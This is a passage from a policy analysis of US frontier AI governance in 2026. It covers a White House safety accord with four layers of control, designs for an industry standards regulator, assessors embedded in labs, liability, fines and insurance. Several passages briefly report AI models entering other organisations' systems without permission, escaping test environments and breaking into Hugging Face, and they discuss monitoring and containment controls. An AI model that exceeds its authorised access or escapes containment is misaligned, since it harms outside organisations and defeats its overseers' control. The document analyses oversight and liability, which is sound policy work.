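On 29 September, five days after the first detailed report about the Standards Authority, President Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page accord at the White House. The executives were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

News reports use two names for what is evidently one document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had also ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Both reports describe the same meeting, the same six companies and the same four steps.

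The companies agreed that anyone who trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** These monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal checking team.** It confirms that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
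- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It assesses independently whether the controls are working.
- **A committee of independent directors.** It oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors and an audit committee on the board. But a financial auditor checks the accounts against rules that the company didn't write. The accord contains no equivalent rules for AI, so, as under the Illinois law, an auditor could approve controls that work as designed but are too weak. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may write the missing rules themselves.

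The controls on hacking respond to a run of accidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face. If that is right, OpenAI already had staff doing part of the internal checking but needed managers who would act on their findings. The accord's committee of independent directors is meant to help by giving staff and auditors somebody other than the managers to report to.

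The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). He promised to name an overseer within days and suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort. He also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. That is a real difficulty for any regulator, but also for the outside auditors on whom the accord depends.

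Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving consumers. That matters because a company that publicly promises to follow the accord and then doesn't may have misled its customers. California also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claims to have the accord's controls might break the law there even though the accord has no legal force.

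*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), notes that the companies already did some of what they promised, or had promised it before. The accord calls for the biggest changes from the signatories that had done the least. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice but signed this accord, which no regulator enforces. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would do. The signatories accepted that Congress might write the steps into law, but Trump said the same day that he would not support guardrails or other limits on AI.

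Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) as a positive step that left other questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw it as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so much on self-policing and expected the consequences of incidents to grow as models improve. Both views are compatible with the accord, since companies can be better than outsiders at designing safeguards and still have too little reason to use them.

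On 9 November, France, Canada and four other countries signed a smaller agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign.

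### Designs for a stronger regulator

Thomas and Nguyen's group published detailed designs for a regulator in the summer, when a supervised body still seemed likely. Nguyen was formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and co-author Elham Tabassi was formerly the chief AI adviser at NIST, the federal standards agency. The table compares their designs with the Standards Authority.

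| | Thomas | Nguyen and colleagues | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every developer above a threshold set by an agency | Not specified | Undecided |
| Board | Majority of independent governors | Seats for allied governments and public-interest groups | Not announced |
| Who can overrule it | A federal agency, then the courts | Not specified | Nobody outside |
| Who tests models | The regulator's own staff | Separate public-interest institutions | Outside testers, possibly its own staff too |
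| Who pays | Providers of computing power | Non-industry money for standards, industry money for testing tools | Not announced |
| Access to models | Required by law, including for internal models | Guaranteed by multiyear agreements, including for internal models | Not announced |

Thomas would begin with every developer that has a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California uses. He would let the supervising agency change the threshold, because it determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules. If established companies controlled the threshold, they could set it low to burden newcomers or high to keep them out of the voting. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules without a vote. Under the reported plan for the Standards Authority, the body itself would write the criteria, so its founders could make the choice that Thomas wanted to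 keep from them.

Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. Member companies would elect the industry governors, so no company would have a guaranteed seat once the membership grew large enough. Each independent governor would need approval from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones. Thomas argues that this would produce independent governors whom industry respects, and the supervising agency could still veto them.

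This voting rule could let industry governors gain a majority by blocking replacements for independent governors. On a board with 12 independent and 10 industry governors, a candidate backed by all 12 independent governors and 5 of the industry ones would have 17 of the 22 votes and still lose. If industry governors blocked replacements until three independent seats were empty, they would have a majority of 10 to 9. Staggered terms would slow this down, and a rule that governors stay on until they are replaced would prevent it. The risk is plausible, as FINRA is now asking the SEC to let it end its own public majority.

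Thomas would give the supervising agency more power than either the SEC or FERC has alone. The agency could order the self-regulator to write a rule on a subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. FERC could not write the rule itself in 2008, when industry voters rejected a grid standard it had ordered. Thomas would limit the agency's edits to listed subjects, require reasons for them and let the courts settle disputes, so that a politicised agency could not take over the drafting.

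The choice of agency is harder than it was when Congress created the SEC. The president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so Thomas expects any supervisor to follow White House politics. He therefore relies on the board for independence, and only the board could remove its members. The SEC, which Bessent's plan named, has long experience supervising self-regulators but lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge biological or cyber risks. Thomas prefers to build on CAISI, as OpenAI also suggested. He would separate its testing work from NIST, which writes standards but doesn't regulate.

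On enforcement, Thomas would have examiners, separate from the people who design the tests, audit a developer's choice of data, its training and its monitoring after release. Models that a company uses only internally would also have to pass the tests, which matters because a dangerous model can escape from a company that never intended to sell it. The regulator could order extra testing or stricter monitoring, while the agency would handle suspensions and large fines. A company could appeal to the board, then to the agency and then to a federal court. Each developer would also appoint safety officers to sign off on tests. These officers might need a licence from the regulator, and the risk of losing it would give them a personal reason to withhold approval.

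The three companies' planned authority would have these powers only if its members granted them by contract. It could withdraw membership or a certificate, but a developer could leave and keep releasing models. It would, however, avoid the constitutional challenges that FINRA faces, because it would exercise no public power.

#### Money and access

The two designs differ most in their funding. Thomas would charge the providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. He thinks this would prevent any single developer from using its contribution as leverage. He also thinks the regulator must offer engineers roughly $1 million a year, which Congress doesn't allow for civil servants. At that salary, a technical staff of 200 would cost $200 million a year, about twice INPO's 2010 budget. Some developers, including Google, also provide computing power, so the levy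 would not fully separate the regulator from them. But they would find it hard to withhold a levy that the law fixes between upper and lower bounds.

Nguyen and colleagues want the standards written without industry money. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid the rating agencies before 2008. Developers would pay only for shared testing equipment, perhaps through the engineering group MLCommons. Institutions with a public mission, such as the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would run the tests. This would separate the people who write the standards from both the people who pay and the people who test. It would address the rating agencies' conflict of interest better than a public majority on the board would, but its weak point is the source of the neutral funding. If Congress provides the money, Congress can also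 cut it, which is why Thomas wanted to avoid annual appropriations.

Each design requires that evaluators have guaranteed access. When Nguyen and colleagues wrote, developers gave evaluators access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. An evaluator who wrote a harsh report might not get to see the next model. Nguyen and colleagues would cover both funding and access in a single multiyear agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

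They raise a problem that FINRA has never had. Tests for dangerous abilities may produce findings that are security secrets, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. They want a small group with security clearances to pass on what the government knows about threats, without letting the government write the tests. The body would publish ratings, keep detailed findings between itself and the company, and classify the most dangerous details. A private authority could not arrange this alone, because only the government can grant clearances.

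Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure frontier risks well. A certificate issued for a model on a particular day provides little assurance once the developer changes the model. They would instead certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and describe early results as provisional. But an auditor can approve a careful process that leads to a bad decision, so process certificates can't replace tests of the model itself.

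### Safety coordination or a moat

Competition law limits what rival companies may agree to do. Few people would object if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly published a method for testing models. But if they agreed not to release any model until it passed, customers might complain that competitors had conspired to restrict supply. An agreement to refuse business to developers without a certificate would be even riskier. Thomas therefore wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until Congress acts, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, which can protect a voluntary agreement between companies from antitrust claims.

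Officials who opposed an antitrust exemption called it moat-digging, meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors. Other industries' history supports this concern. Nasdaq dealers collectively avoided quotes in odd eighths, which cost investors money for years, and ISDA's control of a settlement price led to a European case about keeping exchanges out of the market. An exemption could be much narrower than the companies might like, covering joint tests, shared incident reports and delays in response to a specific danger, but not prices, customers or the right to enter the market.

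Refusing any exemption would leave the authority without legal protection. It could still publish standards and certify auditors, but its lawyers might advise against getting all its members to hold back a dangerous model, which is the strongest action a private safety body could take. This is one reason a body without a supervisor may be both less accountable and less useful than a body with one.

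Smaller developers and developers of open models complain that they will have to live with standards they had no part in writing. They have the most to fear if customers or insurers begin to demand the authority's certificate. Testing costs also fall more heavily on small companies, as Peltzman observed of safety rules in general. Spending $20 million on tests for each release is manageable for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but it exceeds the revenue of a company that earns a few million. Thomas replies that any costs of participating are small compared with the cost of the computing power needed to train a frontier model. That is a good answer for a company that trains at that scale, but not for one that adapts somebody else's open model.

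Critics worry about Meta's likely absence from the first evaluations for the opposite reason. If the authority exempts a company of that size, its standards will miss some models they ought to cover, and its members will have the same excuse for relaxing their safeguards that they have already used in their own frameworks.

Supporters of industry-written rules make two main arguments besides speed and expertise. Thomas accepts that Congress could give a normal agency high salaries, industry funding and quicker procedures, but he says it has never done so, whereas it has repeatedly given those advantages to self-regulators. He also expects companies to want their rivals inspected, because each rule costs some developers more than others. That would help catch a company that cheats on a rule, but it wouldn't help against a rule that is too weak, because every member would save money, just as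 every Nasdaq dealer gained from wide spreads.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, opposes letting developers alone write the rules. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but points out that developers have weakened some of their own commitments and allegedly reinterpreted others. ARI's rival design, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), would have a regulator set the standards after considering industry practice, government analysis and independent research. The regulator could never lower the standards below a level already set. The government could intervene in an emergency that the standards did not cover, subject to quick court review.

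A ban on lowering standards would have stopped retreats like Anthropic's in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. But it could also make a regulator reluctant to set strict rules, because the regulator could not relax them if the danger proved smaller than expected. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised self-regulation in September, according to Stan.

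### Outside assessors inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors into their companies in late 2026 without waiting for a standards body. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access much like its own staff's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

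| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessors | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Can the company veto a report? | No, for METR | Assessors publish independently |
| Can it redact a report? | Yes, narrowly | Yes, for confidential information |
| Can it delay a report? | Not announced | It can request a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

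Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, chose its examiners, and they don't work for an agency that can order it to change. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. Outsiders can therefore learn more from METR than from INPO, whose grades for nuclear plants stay secret.

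The arrangement improves on access that lasts for one release, because an assessor who works inside a company for months can notice things nobody thought to test for. But no American law in force requires either company to have these assessors, so each could choose a more agreeable organisation next time. METR also works with both companies, and its founder was on the list of possible advisers to the Standards Authority, which plans to set the qualifications for auditors. If she took the job, the authority would need someone else to decide whether METR qualified.

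Nguyen and colleagues would deal with ties like these by making evaluation a profession, with stable careers, scholarships and rules about evaluators taking jobs at the companies. That would take years, so the terms for publication matter more in the meantime. Redactions can protect trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker, and a short delay can give a company time to fix a security flaw. But a delay of even a few months could keep a critical report from the public until after the developer had released the model and begun to replace it.

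## Who would pay if an AI safety standard failed

Assessors inside the AI companies can warn of a danger, but they pay nothing if the company ignores them and an accident follows. The three state laws don't set aside money for victims either. People hurt by a very large AI accident in the United States would have to sue under ordinary accident law, which is mostly made by individual states.

### What victims would have to prove

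Many victims would sue for negligence. California's civil code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care", and other states have similar rules. A victim has to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused the injury. In a product liability case, the court asks whether the product was defective, and the maker is liable for some defects however careful it was. American courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product. A 2024 European directive counts software as a product and is due to cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

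Causation would probably be the hardest thing to prove. If terrorists used a model to help make a biological weapon, their victims would have to show that the model's help made a real difference. The developer could answer that the same information was in textbooks and that the terrorists, not the company, committed the crime. California's lawmakers accepted part of this reasoning in their definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that people could get in much the same form without an AI model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

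A California statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, bars developers from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation and argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A published safety framework would weaken the second argument, since a company that has set a threshold for biological weapons can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the danger.

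Following an industry standard helps a defendant but doesn't settle the case. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply radios then, but the court reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. In 2025 Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, similarly argued that an AI developer can already tell a court that it followed a good standard, and that the court should stay free to find the standard inadequate.

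Compliance might protect an AI developer better than it protected the tug owners. Jurors can understand a radio, but they would have little to compare a developer's tests for weapons risks with except other developers' tests. Many of the expert witnesses would also have worked for one of the companies. If courts came to treat the Standards Authority's rules as the normal measure of care, the companies that wrote them would have reduced their own liability without any legislature voting on it.

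### When the developer can't pay

A victim who wins a lawsuit can collect only what the developer and its insurers have. Much of an AI company's market value comes from investors' hopes for future profits. Those hopes would shrink after a catastrophe, so a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars beforehand might have far less to pay victims.

In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are paid first, and accident victims usually share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. If a developer had $20 billion left for these creditors and the victims' claims came to $100 billion, the victims would receive at most 20 cents on the dollar. Their own health, life and property insurers might cover part of the rest, and taxpayers would pay only if the government chose to help.

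### A $1 million fine against a $1 billion loss

A fine can punish a careless developer before anyone is hurt, but the state fines are small. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's threshold for a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million in all three states.

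Suppose a developer skips a test that its safety framework promises, and this raises the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected harm is $10 million (0.01 × $1 billion), but the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million. If the state has a one in five chance of discovering the breach, the expected fine is at most $200,000. A developer that saved $3 million by skipping the test would come out ahead even if the state were certain to discover the breach.

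The result is similar if the harm is measured in deaths. US agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they weigh safety rules, so 51 deaths come to about $660 million, and a 1% chance of them is an expected harm of $6.6 million. If all three states imposed their maximum first fine for the same lapse, the total would be only $3 million. An earlier version of California's bill allowed fines of up to $10 million, which would have matched the expected harm in the first example, but lawmakers cut the maximum to $1 million, according to the California Assembly.

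Besides these fines, the California and Illinois laws leave other legal remedies in place, so victims can still sue for negligence. But the Illinois and New York laws bar victims from suing over a breach of the law itself. Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law has no such express bar, though only the attorney general can seek its fines. The fines apply only to the largest developers, and Illinois won't require even those to follow a framework until January 2028.

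### Proposals to shield developers

Some lawmakers have proposed liability safe harbours, which give developers more protection from lawsuits if they follow a safety standard. California's SB 813 began as an unusually generous one. The March 2025 version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the victim could have recovered compensation only for intentional misconduct.

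Fathom sponsored the bill. It hoped to become one of the certifiers and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because private experts could update standards faster than a government agency. Consumer groups opposed it. So did the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, even though it would have protected companies from lawsuits. The Chamber found the bill's terms vague and objected to keeping industry out of the certifying bodies.

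The committee's staff described a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the victim's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. Staff also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, as the rating agencies had done. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation but could not have changed its plan. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, then agreed to replace immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could overturn with evidence. The bill stalled in another committee in May 2025, according to BillTrack50.

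SB 813 was revived in 2026 and became one of the two auditing laws that Newsom signed in September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no safe harbour. A state agency will set criteria for verification organisations by 2028, but developers don't have to use those organisations. In court, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, which is close to how courts already treat industry standards.

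Illinois considered a different shield, SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion in property damage, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the bill would have required developers to have a public safety plan but had no means of enforcing it. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In July Illinois enacted SB 315, which contains no such shield.

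| Proposal | What the developer had to do | What a victim would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Get the model certified by a private body | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, amended April 2025 | The same | Lack of care, against a presumption of due care |
| SB 813, as signed in 2026 | Nothing, since audits are optional | Lack of care, with any audit as evidence |
| SB 3444, 2026 | Publish a safety plan | Intent or recklessness, for the largest harms only |

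SB 3444 would have protected a careless developer only if the damage was enormous. A developer could have owed $900 million for an accident that caused $900 million in damage, and nothing for one that caused $1.1 billion. Lawmakers sometimes cap liability to keep a useful industry insurable, as they did for nuclear power, but nuclear plant owners first pay a large fixed sum. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault usually doesn't matter when a company does something highly dangerous, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness holds developers to a very low standard.

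The bankruptcy safe harbours for derivatives also moved losses onto people who hadn't agreed to the contract. If a bank failed, its trading partners recovered more and its other creditors less. But the trading partners still had to pay their own debts, and some of the other creditors, such as bondholders, could charge more interest for the risk. Under SB 3444 or the first version of SB 813, the developer would have owed many victims nothing, and a pedestrian or a hospital patient can't charge a developer for the risk.

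The liability shields would also have reduced developers' incentive to do more than a standard required. In the earlier example, a $3 million test would have prevented $10 million of expected harm. If the certifier didn't require the test, a developer that expected to pay for accidents would still run it, but a shielded developer's only financial reason to run it would be to protect its reputation.

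### What insurers will cover

Insurance could pay victims when a developer can't, and an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to check how careful the developer is. But insurers have been backing away from AI risk. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, found that in August they were preparing to exclude it. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. Ordinary businesses buy these policies, so a hospital or shop that uses somebody else's model may have no cover.

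EconoFact explains that insurers lack reliable data on AI accidents and fear extremely high losses. It adds that many existing policies still cover AI risks, and that exclusions may be hard to apply when nobody can prove that AI was involved. Insurers also worry about many claims at once. House fires are easy to insure because they are spread over time and each year's premiums pay for that year's fires, but a fault in one widely used model could injure thousands of customers in the same week. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that insurers can't afford a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

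The developers have some insurance, but not enough for a catastrophe. Semafor reported that OpenAI's policy for emerging AI risks might pay up to $300 million, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the smallest property loss that the state laws call catastrophic.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that losses from an AI catastrophe could exceed insurers' expertise as well as their capacity. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It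 is better evidence about Anthropic's insurance, because Anthropic knows the terms of its policies.

The filing also disclosed that insurance hadn't fully paid for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company had promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Those promises protect the parties who hold them only while Anthropic can pay.

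The AI insurance market may improve. Insurers lost heavily on cyber attacks in the 2010s because they had no claims history to set prices from, then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and built better models of the risk. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy changes to build the market, which he thinks would speed up adoption. Cyber insurers learned from thousands of ordinary claims. AI insurers can learn about everyday mistakes in the same way, but they have no claims to learn from for a disaster that has never happened.

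### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could instead make developers pay for catastrophic harm whether or not they were careless, which is called strict liability. The main objection is that it would slow useful work, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model caused but receive only part of the benefit. For example, a model might be worth $500 million to society, including $100 million in profit for its developer, and carry a one in fifty chance of a $10 billion accident. The expected harm is $200 million, so society would gain $300 million on average, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $100 million and wouldn't release the model. Under negligence law, a careful developer would owe nothing and would release it.

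The reply is that when the developer is excused, other people pay the $200 million, including some who never used the model. If the public wants the wider benefits, the government can subsidise them openly. If the possible accident is ten times larger, the expected harm rises to $2 billion, and society is better off without the model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with state lawmakers on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that shielding developers is the opposite of what lawmakers should do.

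The case for strict liability is stronger for catastrophes than for everyday mistakes. If a chatbot gives a customer a bad recipe, negligence law works reasonably well, and strict liability would add costs for little benefit. After a rare disaster, strict liability means a jury doesn't have to decide how careful the developer should have been, which nobody agrees on. But it still can't make a bankrupt company pay, and it could favour small firms with little to lose over large ones that could compensate their victims.

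Compulsory insurance would deal with that problem if insurers offered enough of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers requiring frontier developers to carry it. At present, a law that set the minimum at $10 billion might stop development, because even OpenAI has reportedly found no more than $300 million of cover. Congress faced a similar shortage after 11 September 2001, when insurers began excluding terrorism. In 2002 it required them to offer terrorism cover and committed the government to sharing the largest losses. Doing the same for AI would compensate victims, but taxpayers would carry part of the developers' risk unless the government charged for it.

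An industry pool, like the one for nuclear accidents, would give developers a reason to watch each other. But about 100 reactors share the nuclear pool, and there are only a few frontier developers. If six of them each promised to pay up to $5 billion after an accident, the pool would cover $30 billion of a $100 billion loss. The accident might also ruin investors' confidence in all six, leaving them unable to raise the money when they owed it. Collecting the money in advance would avoid this, although the companies would probably want a cap on their liability in return, as the nuclear industry has.
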